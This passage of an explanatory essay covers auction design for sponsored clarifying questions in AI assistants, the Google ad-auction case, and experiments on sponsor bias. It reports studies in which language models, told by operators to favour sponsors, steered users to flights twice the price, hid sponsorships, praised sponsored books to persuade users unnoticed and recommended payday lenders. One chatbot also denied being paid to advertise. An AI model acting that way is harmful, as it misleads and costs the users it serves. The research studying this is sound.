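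Sellers can sometimes profit from lying in first-price auctions too. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) studies a seller with a private cost of giving up the item, which determines its best reserve price. In the paper's example, two bidders each value the item at 1 or 2, with equal chances, and the seller's cost is either 0 or 0.7. A seller with no cost should set a reserve of 1, and a bidder with a high value then bids about 1.67. Once the first bidder has bid 1.67, the seller can falsely tell the second that its cost is high and the reserve is 2. Half the time the second bidder values the item at 2 and pays that price. Otherwise the seller still has the first bid, so it averages 1.83 instead of 1.67.

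A company running an assistant has a private cost of this kind if some ads drive users away, because only the company can measure how many leave. It could use that cost as an excuse to quote different reserve prices to different advertisers. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang show that announcing the reserve publicly prevents this in a first-price auction, and that an ascending auction stays credible without an announcement.

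Sornwanee (2026), in *Very Credible Auction*, considers a setting with no binding rules. The bidders are ordinary users, whose conversations with a platform work as informal bids. The platform may privately ask each of them follow-up questions, and it decides only afterwards whom to sell to and at what price. Even a first-price auction fails under these conditions. With two bidders and values spread evenly between zero and one dollar, each bids half its value. A platform that receives a bid of 30 cents can infer a value of 60 cents and ask for 60, and the bidder has no reason to refuse. If the company also sets the price of the shoes, it could use a user's answer to a clarifying prompt in the same way, since "I am an experienced trail runner" may well identify someone who will pay more.

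### What the court found at Google

The best field evidence comes from the US antitrust case over Google's search business. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) restates the court's 2024 findings that Google had for years adjusted its auctions for search text ads in ways that raised prices, and that advertisers hadn't noticed. Google raised prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for ordinary fluctuations, or "noise".

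The judge's findings concern changes that Google rarely announced, and the judge did not say that Google had invented any bids. But unannounced changes make a bill about as hard for an advertiser to check as invented bids would. Advertisers called the pricing a "black box", and they could hardly tell whether Google was following its rules without knowing the current rules.

In 2014, Google also removed an option that let advertisers limit their bids to searches that almost exactly matched their keywords. More advertisers then entered each auction, and prices rose. An assistant can get a similar effect by choosing questions that keep more advertisers interested in the same user.

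Advertisers also lost information in 2020, when Google cut back its reports on which searches had triggered an ad, leaving out keywords whose ads drew few clicks. The plaintiffs asked the court to make Google restore these reports and extend them to every ad shown, clicked or not. The judge refused, partly because this would go far beyond the harm found at trial and because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that it would increase competition. The judge did order Google to disclose material changes to its ad auctions.

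Advertisers appear to see even less of what happens in AI Mode. According to Rijo, Google has published nothing on how often its multiturn ads run or how they perform at each turn. US advertisers' search and shopping campaigns are automatically eligible for AI Mode, and advertisers can't opt out of AI Mode alone. So the company that sold Schwartz's leather phone case can't find out why AI Mode asked the iPhone-or-Android question, or compare sales after it with sales after other questions.

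### Which repairs reach the question?

Outsiders can't tell whether the assistant broke the auction's rules unless those rules are published. But published rules alone don't let anyone verify the payments or the choice of question, except that in a first-price auction each winner can check its own bill. The disclosures ordered from Google would reveal a little more, but mainly about prices. The judge suggested they cover changes that Google expects to raise the typical advertiser's prices by more than some threshold. An assistant could start asking less useful questions without crossing such a threshold.

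Dianat and Freer suggest that sellers disclose the two highest bids. In a second-price auction, this would expose an invented bid of 9.50 if B and C can see the list and find that neither of them made it. It wouldn't expose a shill, whose bid really is on the list. In the end-to-end auction, two bids aren't enough even to check the payments. An advertiser would need all the bids, the candidate questions and the estimated rates. With those, it could recompute the choice of question and its own bill. But every competitor could do the same, and the company would be publishing its most valuable predictions.

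A confidential log avoids that problem. For each conversation, the company would record the bids, the candidate questions, the estimates and when it fixed each of them, and an outside auditor would rerun a sample. This checks both the payments and the choice among the listed questions. The estimates are harder to check because the auditor can compare them with what users did only for questions that were shown. To get data on the others, the assistant would occasionally have to ask a question picked at random, which costs some revenue and gives a few users a worse question.

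Cryptography can replace some of the trust in the auditor. In a commitment scheme, a bidder sends a scrambled version of its bid, which nobody else can read and the bidder can't change later. In the deferred revelation auction, all bidders first send their commitments, the auctioneer passes these on to everyone, and the bidders then reveal their bids. The assistant can no longer invent a bid of 9.50 after seeing A's 10. It could still commit to fake bids at many prices and reveal only the convenient ones, so anyone who doesn't reveal a committed bid pays a fine.

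This auction avoids the trilemma in two rounds, as long as nobody can break the encryption. The original version didn't work for every distribution of bidders' values. *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (2022) presents a design that works for far more of them.

For prompts, the protection mostly covers only the payments. According to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026), researchers have extended the deferred revelation auction from one item to settings where the groups of bidders that can win together form a matroid, a structure in which bidders can replace one another in an orderly way. The auction isn't credible outside such settings. A clarifying question doesn't fit this framework because it changes what the slot is worth to every advertiser instead of picking a group of winners. So a commitment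 scheme could secure an ordinary auction for the ad slot, but nobody seems to have shown that it would secure the end-to-end auction.

The assistant could also seal its own menu and estimates before the bids arrive. Then it couldn't drop the terrain question after seeing that only two brands had bid, or adjust a conversion rate to raise a bidder's bill, although the menu it sealed could still be a bad one.

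An auditor would have to examine the company's code, the training of the model that writes the questions, and the tests used to decide which versions to keep to find out how the menu came about. The Google judgment provides for similar scrutiny of pricing, through a technical committee and an agreement on access to source code and algorithms. This arrangement has been slow to start. According to the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), the committee's first three members were fully engaged only from 30 March 2026. By 4 May, two seats were still empty, the parties hadn't signed the source code agreement, and the reporting of auction changes hadn't begun. Three days later, the judge denied Google's request to suspend part of the judgment during its appeal, though Google may ask again, according to MLex's *Google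 denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026).

An auditor with that kind of access could see whether a product team had tested several menus and kept the one that earned the most. Whether this broke a rule would depend on what the company had promised. If it promised only to maximize advertiser welfare over "the available questions", it made no commitment about which questions should be available. The auditor might then find clear evidence of steering and still have to report that the auction ran as announced.

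## Do language models favour sponsors when asked to, and do users notice?

An auction can pick the question and set the payments, but a language model usually writes the candidate questions and the answer that appears after a click. The company can tell that model to favor sponsors, and VCG payments don't govern what it then writes. Researchers have mostly tested such instructions on recommendations, where it is easy to see which option serves the user.

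### Flights at twice the price

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models play the assistant on a flight-booking site. The instructions named a few randomly chosen partner airlines and suggested that the model prioritize them. The user wanted a flight on a fixed route and date, and the model could recommend a sponsored flight or an unsponsored one that cost roughly half as much. Each user's job and circumstances hinted at a high or a low income. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and implied income level.

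On average across these settings, 18 of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 50%, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

The models recommended the sponsored flight to richer users 64.1% of the time and to poorer users 48.6% of the time. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and only 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. Richer users got nothing for the extra few hundred dollars, though that sum matters less to them. A clarifying question can therefore cost the user money even if nobody sponsored it. If the answer to "Is this a business trip?" suggests a high income, many of these models would probably recommend the sponsored flight more often.

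In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues told the models how much money the user had and whether the site's commission was 1%, 10% or 20%. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but few responded consistently to the commission. When the user could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the more expensive one in 21% of trials on average. The outcome of an auction depends on how much each sponsor offers, so a model with a general instruction to favor sponsors is a poor approximation of an auction.

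Telling models to act only in the customer's interest worked at least partly on many of them, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

### When the user has already chosen

In the experiment closest to a sponsored prompt, the user asks to book with a particular airline that isn't a sponsor. The model has information about a more expensive sponsored flight, and it can either book what the user wants or mention the alternative. As with a suggested question, the model determines whether to present a new option and how to word it.

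The table gives results for five models that reasoned before answering, with poorer users first and richer users second. The last two columns count only the trials in which the model mentioned the sponsored flight.

| Model | Brought up the sponsored flight | Described it more favorably | Didn't disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% / 100% | 93% / 97% | 38% / 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94% / 93% | 18% / 43% | 84% / 81% |
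| Gemini 3 Pro | 66% / 93% | 3% / 34% | 74% / 65% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 56% / 69% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 53% / 31% | 11% / 16% | 83% / 96% |

Some models favoured sponsors less when they reasoned before answering. When Claude 4.5 Opus answered directly, it brought up the sponsored flight for 82% of poorer users and 90% of richer ones.

Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, and the first four models in the table hid the price in at most 1% of these trials. A user who sees that the sponsored flight costs twice as much can turn it down and lose only a moment, so mentioning it does little harm by itself. Slanted wording matters more. Because the researchers chose the sponsors at random, an impartial model would describe the sponsored flight as the better one at most half the time, even if it ignored the price. Grok did so almost every time. A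 company can fix the missing disclosure by adding its own label, but a label can't fix slanted wording.

The models didn't withhold help to create demand for a sponsor. When a student asked a math question, all ten models tested solved it, though Grok also mentioned a sponsored study service in 47% of its answers. In another test, the models had instructions to promote payday lenders when necessary for the user's benefit, and the user was in serious financial trouble. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended a payday lender in at most 1% of trials, while the other nine models did so in at least 60%.

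### What a second team found

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models from the original list. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. All ten recommended it more often to richer users. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by 78 to 80 percentage points, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed it by at most 7 points.

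The general pattern replicated better than the individual rates. When the user had already chosen an airline, GPT-3.5 Turbo mentioned the sponsored alternative in 11% of trials, compared with 73% to 86% in the original study. GPT-4o did so in 79%, within the original range.

The closer match that Maier and colleagues emphasize seems to compare figures in different units. They put GPT-3.5's lean toward the sponsored flight, before accounting for wealth and commission, at 0.81, compared with 0.86 in the original study. Two things suggest that the original values are probabilities. They all lie between 0 and 1, and the value is zero for Claude 4.5 Opus with reasoning switched on, a setting in which it never recommended the sponsored flight to richer users. The new figure is in log-odds, where zero would mean an even chance and 0.81 corresponds to a probability of about 69%.

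The team also made three mistakes when they first rebuilt the experiment from its published description. Like Wu and colleagues, they used a second language model to judge the replies. One judge used up its word allowance on private reasoning and returned no verdicts, so the rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7% when they expected about 65%. Some models put their answers in a separate field that the software ignored, so it stored empty replies. Another error came from a judge that read the tested models' private reasoning and counted the words "Sponsoring Partners" there as telling the user about the sponsorship, which made the concealment rate look like 3% instead of roughly 96%.

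Even after the corrections, the results depended on the judge. On the same 1,000 replies, the rate of sponsored recommendations was 47% according to GPT-4o, 65% according to gpt-oss-120b and 71% according to GPT-4o mini. The judges agreed least about whether a reply had disclosed the sponsorship, so the last column of the table above is the least reliable. Newer judges are also inconsistent. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked eight recent models which of two ad placements was better, and even the most stable reversed about a quarter of their verdicts when the options swapped places.

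### Can users protect themselves?

Maier and colleagues then tested four short sentences that a user could add to the request for a flight.

| What the user adds | Sponsored recommendations, ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel advisor | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favor sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
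| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table first, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

When the researchers had the site itself instruct GPT-4o to serve only the customer, the rate fell from 45% to 26%. The request for a table reduced it to zero.

The request for a table, which the paper's title credits for the improvement, also tells the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. Even without a table, the same criterion lowers the rate to 2.4% for the open-weight models. Maier and colleagues didn't test a table without this criterion, so most of the improvement may come from users saying exactly what they want.

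That makes the method hard to use against a steered question. A beginner who doesn't know that trail shoes and road shoes differ can't tell the assistant which criterion to apply, and the clarifying question is meant to find that out. A neutral table could still help once the assistant has the right information, but it can't show the user which question the assistant should have asked.

### Do people notice?

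*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and Calvano, 2024) was an early report that a chatbot could shift people's choices without their noticing. Later experiments give a better idea of how often people notice and whether labels help.

In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024; since retitled *Ads that Talk Back*), 179 people used a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals and drafting cover letters. One group saw no ads, a second saw unlabeled product mentions woven into the answers, and a third saw such mentions with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner. Within each group, some people used GPT-3.5 and others used GPT-4o, which made six conditions of about 30 people each.

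About half of the people who had the link didn't notice it, and only four clicked it. Most participants in the ad groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising, and some thought the links were references. People who used GPT-4o rated its answers as more credible and helpful with unlabeled ads than with no ads, but the groups were so small that this is weak evidence. After learning about the ads, many participants called the practice manipulative. Roughly 18 asked the chatbot itself about the ads, and one complained that it had denied being paid to advertise.

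Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran a much larger study, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They promised 2,012 regular e-book readers a book of their choice from a catalog of about 5,500. Participants chose using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

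| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

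A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. In the third group, only 22.3% of participants noticed any bias.

What the chatbots said influenced users' choices, while moving sponsored books to the top or switching from a search page to a chatbot made little difference. The chatbots praised the sponsored books and gave the others caveats or flat descriptions. Users were especially likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot talked down the alternatives more, though this is only a correlation.

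The share of sponsored choices was 5.7 percentage points lower with the labels and the warning, but judging by the paper's standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 12 points to no drop. The labeled version also ran in a separate study about two weeks later, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between the first three rows.

Whether the persuasion harmed anyone is harder to establish. Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in exchange for their book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between groups, and they take this as a sign of genuine conviction. But most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so the result may reflect a lack of interest in any of these books more than conviction. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs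 fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and 1.2 points in the search group.

These instructions were stronger than the suggestion Wu and colleagues used, and they applied to the sales talk. A sponsored prompt is a single line, so it has little room to praise one product and belittle nine others. It may also bother people less than an ad inside the answer. Ai and colleagues collected 18,576 human judgments of the same ads in different positions. People tended to prefer positions where the ad was less visible, and a "Sponsored" label shifted their preference toward the end of the answer, where suggested follow-up questions usually appear.

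### Answering questions makes people less careful

A clarifying question may also affect how closely users check the recommendation that follows. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people and no sponsors. Participants used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Half answered two clarifying questions before getting a recommendation, and the other half got one straight away. Two out of three recommendations broke one of the requirements on the participant's list.

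| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted the answer unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood them better, but they didn't report trusting it more.

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the assistant tailored its answer to what people had said in response to its questions, whereas the other group got one of two options at random. A comparison within the group that answered questions is more worrying. Participants pointed out a mistake 23% of the time when it concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 37% of the time when it concerned another topic. For example, suppose a user needs the lock installed within a week and, when the assistant asks, says they would rather install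 it alone than have someone do it. If the assistant then recommends a self-installation lock that takes two weeks to arrive, the mistake concerns installation, which it had asked about.

If this carries over to shopping with sponsors, answering a sponsored prompt could make users less critical of the products that follow, an effect that none of the auction models include. For example, a runner who has just answered a question about trails may be more likely to buy the trail shoes shown next, whether or not they suit the runner. An assistant that learns conversion rates from clicks and sales would count this as a better match.

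### The missing experiment

None of these studies has a model choose clarifying questions under an auction, and nobody appears to have published one that does. The closest is a simulation. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, uses one model to ask a question and another to recommend a product. Only the first knows who the sponsor is. In one example, a user chooses between two pairs of headphones. (The question mentions only comfort and battery life, so "sound" here is a stand-in for the third feature.)

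| | Price | Sound | Comfort | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones A | $103 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Headphones B | $114 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

Suppose the maker of B is the sponsor, and the assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" The batteries are equally good, so the answer can favor only B. A user who cares mainly about sound, a little about comfort and least about battery life will honestly say comfort. The second model then recommends B, which is worth 0.525 to this user on Li's scale, while A would have been worth 0.760. Another user, who cares mainly about comfort, gives the same answer and gets the right headphones, so someone who reads the two conversations can't tell which user lost out.

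Li tried three instructions on 40 cases. The first asked for a useful question, the second added that the platform benefits from one product but told the model to stay helpful, and the third told it to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's. The second model picked the sponsored product in 40%, 40% and 70% of cases under the three instructions, respectively. Compared with the first instruction, the third left the user worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

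The mild instruction therefore changed nothing, unlike the similar one in the flight experiments. GPT-6 Sol, which wrote the questions, is newer than the models in those experiments, and the task was so simple that the most useful question was probably obvious. But even if the model doesn't favour sponsors, the company can still steer users by showing whichever of the model's questions earns the most.

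Li's results also suggest that auditors should check the assistant's clarifying questions as well as its recommendations. A judging model checked 20 conversations from the third group and found every recommendation consistent with the user's answer. A separate check flagged all 20 because the question didn't cover the main trade-off.

Li's simulation has no bids, payments or real shoppers, and all its products follow the same template. A proper test would need all three, as well as more varied products. Before the assistant asks anything, researchers would have to record what participants need, since the question might change what they say they want. They could also let participants swap the product after seeing the full range.

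Researchers would then fix a menu of questions and randomly assign each participant to a selection rule. One rule would pick the most useful question for the user, another the question with the highest advertiser welfare, a third the question with the highest revenue, and a fourth a question at random. If everything else stays the same, differences in what people buy must come from the question. For each rule, they would measure how many people buy the product that suits them best, what the advertisers gain, what the assistant earns, and how many users notice that a sponsor influenced the question. They should also vary the number of advertisers, because the theory predicts the sharpest conflict when only two compete. Having people play the advertisers, each with an assigned value per sale, would show whether bidders report their values honestly.

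A second part of the experiment would let a model write the menu, with and without information about sponsors. The version without sponsors is essential because researchers could otherwise mistake a model's preference for a famous brand for the effect of a payment. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models lists of ten skincare products that were identical except for the brand name. Only one brand in each list was real, and the models recommended it in all 670 trials. An advantage of less than a tenth of a star in customer ratings was enough for an invented brand to be recommended half the time.

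By a standard calculation, the experiment would need about 180 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the one in the three-brand example, where the share of users who found something to buy fell from 82.5% to 70%. Detecting a drop half that size would take almost four times as many people.

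## Can the user's interest be written into the payment rule?

For the runner with the sore knee, the most useful question is whether running hurts. In the market with only a trail brand and a road brand, asking it yields an advertiser welfare of 15, the same as asking nothing, because the answer doesn't affect which shoes the runner will buy. Asking about terrain yields 24, so an assistant that follows the rules of the end-to-end auction will ask that instead. Charging the brands differently won't change the choice, because the auction picks the question with the highest total advertiser welfare, which doesn't include the runner's interest. The standard fix is to add the runner's interest to the total.

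### A bidder who never pays

Let $u(\ell)$ be what question $\ell$ is worth to the user in dollars, compared with asking nothing. It is negative if the question costs the user more in time, annoyance or bad advice than it gives back. Let $\lambda$ be the weight that the assistant puts on the user. The assistant now asks the question

$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{\ell} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{\sigma \mid \ell}\big[\max_j b_j\,\alpha_j(\ell,\sigma)\big] + \lambda\,u(\ell) \Big\}$$

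and advertiser $i$ pays

$$p_i = \max_{\ell} \Big\{ SW_{-i}(\ell) + \lambda\,u(\ell) \Big\} - \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{\sigma \mid \ell^*}\Big[\sum_{j \neq i} b_j\,\alpha_j(\ell^*,\sigma)\,q_j(\sigma)\Big] + \lambda\,u(\ell^*) \Big\}$$

The user term appears in both parts of the payment, so an advertiser pays for the harm its presence does to the user as well as to its rivals. Honest bidding is still a dominant strategy, by the same proof as before. Advertiser $i$'s bid doesn't enter the first part of the payment, and an honest bid makes the assistant maximize the rest of the advertiser's expected gain, which now includes $\lambda\,u(\ell^*)$. The user term acts like a report from an extra bidder who never pays and whom no advertiser can influence. The proof requires that $u$ and $\lambda$ not depend on the bids, but $u$ doesn't have to be accurate and $\lambda$ doesn't have to be positive.

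At full weight ($\lambda = 1$), the assistant asks about the knee if that question is worth at least 9 more to the user than the terrain question. If only one runner in ten has a sore knee and the others don't care which question is asked, the knee question has to be worth at least 90 more to the runner with the sore knee.

### When a question costs the user something

Suppose instead that the terrain question interrupts an answer the user was reading, and the targeted question doesn't. The terrain question leads 24 to 20.25, so if harm to the user gets full weight, the targeted question wins once that harm exceeds 3.75.

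If the cost is 5, the terrain question now scores 19, and the assistant asks the targeted question. Without the trail brand, the road brand and the user could get at most 9 together. They still get 9, so the trail brand pays nothing. Without the road brand, the trail brand and the user could get 15 together. They get 11.25 (a quarter of 45), so the road brand pays the difference, 3.75.

The trail brand would earn more from the terrain question and could get it by bidding 70 instead of 50. It would then pay 5, the user's whole cost, and its gain would drop from 11.25 to 10. If the assistant left the user out of the second part of the payment, the trail brand would pay nothing for the false bid and its gain would rise to 15.

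The weight matters as much as the cost. The next table keeps the true cost at 5 and changes only how much of it the assistant counts. (These are new calculations from the numbers of Bhawalkar and colleagues, whose model has no user term.)

| Weight on the user | Question asked | Trail brand pays | Road brand pays | Assistant's revenue | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Terrain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
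| 0.5 | Terrain | 2.50 | 2.50 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.7 | Terrain | 3.50 | 3.50 | 7 | 5 |
| 1 | Targeted | 0 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 0 |

In the second and third rows, VCG charges each brand the full cost that the assistant counted, because if either brand dropped out, a question would create no advertiser welfare and the assistant wouldn't interrupt the user. The assistant therefore collects the counted cost twice, and the user gets none of the money. An assistant that maximized only revenue would set the weight just below 0.75, keep asking the question that bothers the user, and earn almost 7.50. The brands would bid honestly in every row.

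### Hidden costs in search ads

In 2007, Zoë Abrams and Michael Schwarz proposed this idea for search ads. They argued that an ad has a hidden cost if it disappoints the people who click on it, because they will click on fewer ads in the future. Under their proposal, the search engine would take this cost into account when it ranks and prices ads, which would also give advertisers a reason to treat users better.

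A hidden cost in this sense is a loss to the search engine, so it includes harm to users only if they notice the harm and change their behavior. If a user buys the wrong shoes but doesn't blame the search engine and keeps using it as before, the search engine loses nothing.

Deployed auctions use simpler measures of quality. *Sponsored Question Answering* (Mordo, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2024) notes that the more developed search auctions rank ads partly by measures such as the predicted click rate. OpenAI weights bids in ChatGPT by relevance. These measures keep out ads that nobody wants. But the predicted click rate is also part of the effective value, so an auction that multiplies bids by it still adds up what advertisers stand to gain.

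### Measuring distance from the ad-free answer

Researchers have recently proposed several auctions for ads in AI-generated text that count the user's interest separately. None of them chooses a clarifying question, but they all need a numerical measure of that interest. The most common measure is how much the answer with the ad differs from the answer the model would have given without it.

Mordo and colleagues blend each ad with the ad-free answer, then add the user's benefit from the blended answer to the advertiser's bid. The highest sum wins, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won:

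$$p_{\text{winner}} = b_{\text{second}} + u_{\text{second}} - u_{\text{winner}}$$

If A bids 10 for an answer worth 2 to the user and B bids 7 for an answer worth 6, B wins with a total of 13 to A's 12 and pays 6. The paper proves that honest bidding is a dominant strategy, but also that the user doesn't always get the best available answer, since a high bid can make up for a worse answer. The ad-free answer isn't among the candidates, so the user sees an ad even if every ad makes the answer worse. The paper is purely theoretical and measures the user's benefit by comparing word frequencies.

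In *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (Han and Dai, 2026), the ad-free material does compete in the auction. The company assigns it a value based on its relevance to the user's question, and an ad qualifies only if its bid times its own relevance is at least that value. Less relevant ads therefore face a higher reserve price. Han and Dai prove that honest bidding is a dominant strategy both in a version that picks one source for each part of the answer and in a VCG version that picks a set of ads at once.

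In one experiment, a user asks what to visit in Hawaii and gets a three-sentence answer. An earlier auction put an ad in every sentence, including one for skincare. Han and Dai's three versions ran about two ads on average, stayed closer to the ad-free answer and earned more per ad. The version that can pick the same ad repeatedly earned 1.64 per ad, compared with 1.13 for its earlier counterpart. But because fewer ads ran, multiplying earnings per ad by the number of ads suggests that this version earned about 4% more per answer than its counterpart, while the other two earned 14% and 19% less than theirs.

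Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Advertising*, let advertisers influence each token, the word or piece of a word that a model generates in one step. For the token at position $t$, let $g_t$ be the probability that the ad-free model would have produced it, and let $h_t$ be the probability with advertisers involved. The auction aims to maximize the expected value of

$$\text{advertiser value} - \beta \sum_t \big(\ln h_t - \ln g_t\big)$$

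The second part represents the user's cost, and $\beta$ is its weight. At any point in the answer, an advertiser that has been honest so far does best to stay honest. With $n$ advertisers, the auction falls short of the best possible total by at most $\beta \log n$. This gap vanishes as $\beta$ approaches zero, but the user's cost then no longer counts.

The experiments used search queries about workouts, vacations and cars, with three advertisers for each topic. Besides the distance measure, the team used a quality rubric that covers relevance, fluency, and how natural, factual and intrusive the ads are. One rival method was MOSAIC, which Ermis Soumalias, Michael Curry and Sven Seuken introduced in 2024. It generates several complete answers, scores them by their total value to the advertisers, and picks one by a weighted lottery. MOSAIC also penalizes distance from the ad-free model and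 makes honest reporting a dominant strategy, but Han and Dai point out that it needs more computation as the number of advertisers grows.

| Method | Advertiser value | User's cost by distance | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad-free text, winner chosen afterward | 0.36 | 0 | 53.9 |
| MOSAIC | 0.56 | 0.12 | 60.4 |
| Ad edited into a finished answer | 0.40 | 0.23 | 66.5 |
| Token-level auction | 0.86 | 0.34 | 66.5 |

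(The cost column is the paper's advertiser value minus its welfare figure.) The two measures of the user's interest disagree almost completely. By distance, the ad-free text is best for the user, with a cost of zero, and the token-level auction is worst. By the rubric, the ad-free text is the worst of the four, probably because an answer without an ad can't score well for how naturally it includes one. An auction that used the rubric as its user term would count the ad as a benefit to the user.

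Distance has a different weakness with clarifying prompts. Li's simulation has two headphone questions, one about the features that matter and one that leaves out the rival's strength. They could differ by a word or two, so a small distance in the text can still lead the user to miss the better headphones.

### Asking a model what the user would think

The company can have a language model judge how satisfied the user would be, instead of comparing texts. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for an assistant that recommends restaurants in a food court. Each restaurant gets a strength level from 0, which excludes it, to 4, which produces the pushiest sales talk. One model stands in for each restaurant and another for the user, and the auction looks for the combination of levels with the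 highest total value to the restaurants and the user. This search runs offline, perhaps once an hour, because testing a combination means generating many answers.

The payments are VCG payments with a user term. As printed, the second part of the formula adds up only the other advertisers' values, but the derivation that follows works only if that part also includes the user's value, for the same reason as in the shoe example. Because the search may miss the best combination, an advertiser may gain by lying, but if the chosen combination falls short of the best by at most $\varepsilon$, the gain is also at most $\varepsilon$.

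In a simulation with two restaurants and five types of simulated user, the best version reached an average total of 190.7 with a large computing budget, compared with 187.0 for a standard search method. These totals combine the restaurants' values with the user's, so they don't show whether users gained anything.

In *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions*, Yun, Xu and colleagues (2026) include the user's interest in the prices. They find the units inside a language model that make it more likely to mention a particular brand, and sell advertisers the right to amplify some of them. Each advertiser gets a menu of amplification strengths and their prices. In one example, the Red Cross can choose a brief mention for free, more detail and a web link for 0.372, or an earlier place in the answer for 0.419.

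A neural network sets the prices to maximize revenue plus a weighted score for answer quality. A language model assigns that score based on relevance and coherence. An advertiser's own bid doesn't affect the menu of prices it is offered, so the advertiser has no reason to misstate its value. As the researchers raised the weight on quality, users did better and the company earned less. In one of the two cases they plotted, revenue dropped to zero because the settings that attracted clicks were far from those that served users. In the other, the company could raise quality and still earn a good deal of revenue.

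*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses VCG to place finished ads between the sentences of an answer. It defines welfare as the total for advertisers and the platform, which leaves out the user. The format protects the user instead, since the answer doesn't change, the company can screen the ads in advance, and each ad can carry a label. The auction also favors ads that fit the surrounding text, as judged by a language model whose scores correlate with average human ratings at about 0.66. This format would help less with a sponsored prompt, because the question is the ad and there is no separate answer to leave unchanged.

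### Who sets the number?

In all of these auctions, the company or a model it controls estimates the user's interest, and the company decides how much weight to give that estimate. Han and Dai's Hawaii example shows how much depends on that decision. They value the ad-free material at $2q_0^{0.8}$, where $q_0$ is its relevance, and suggest that companies could learn this function from data. The next table applies their formula to the published bids and relevance scores, replacing the 2 with other numbers.

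| Multiplier | Lowest bid for a lodging ad | Lowest bid for a skincare ad | Ads that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | All five |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.71 | Four, including skincare |
| 2 | 2.50 | 3.41 | Airline and lodging |
| 3 | 3.75 | 5.12 | None |

The skincare company bid 2, so it can still win at a multiplier of 1 but not at a multiplier of 2. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy in every row, and a company could describe any of the first three rows as an auction that takes quality into account.

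Writing the user's interest into the payment rule is hard partly because bids are in dollars and the user's interest usually isn't. Someone has to decide how many cents a point of similarity or coherence is worth. Advertisers put a dollar value on their own interests when they bid, but users don't bid. Xu and colleagues surveyed 48 people in April 2025, and 64.6% called ads in AI answers unacceptable, while 4.2% called them acceptable. That is a clear result for a small survey, but it doesn't show whether an ad costs the user a tenth of a cent or a dollar.

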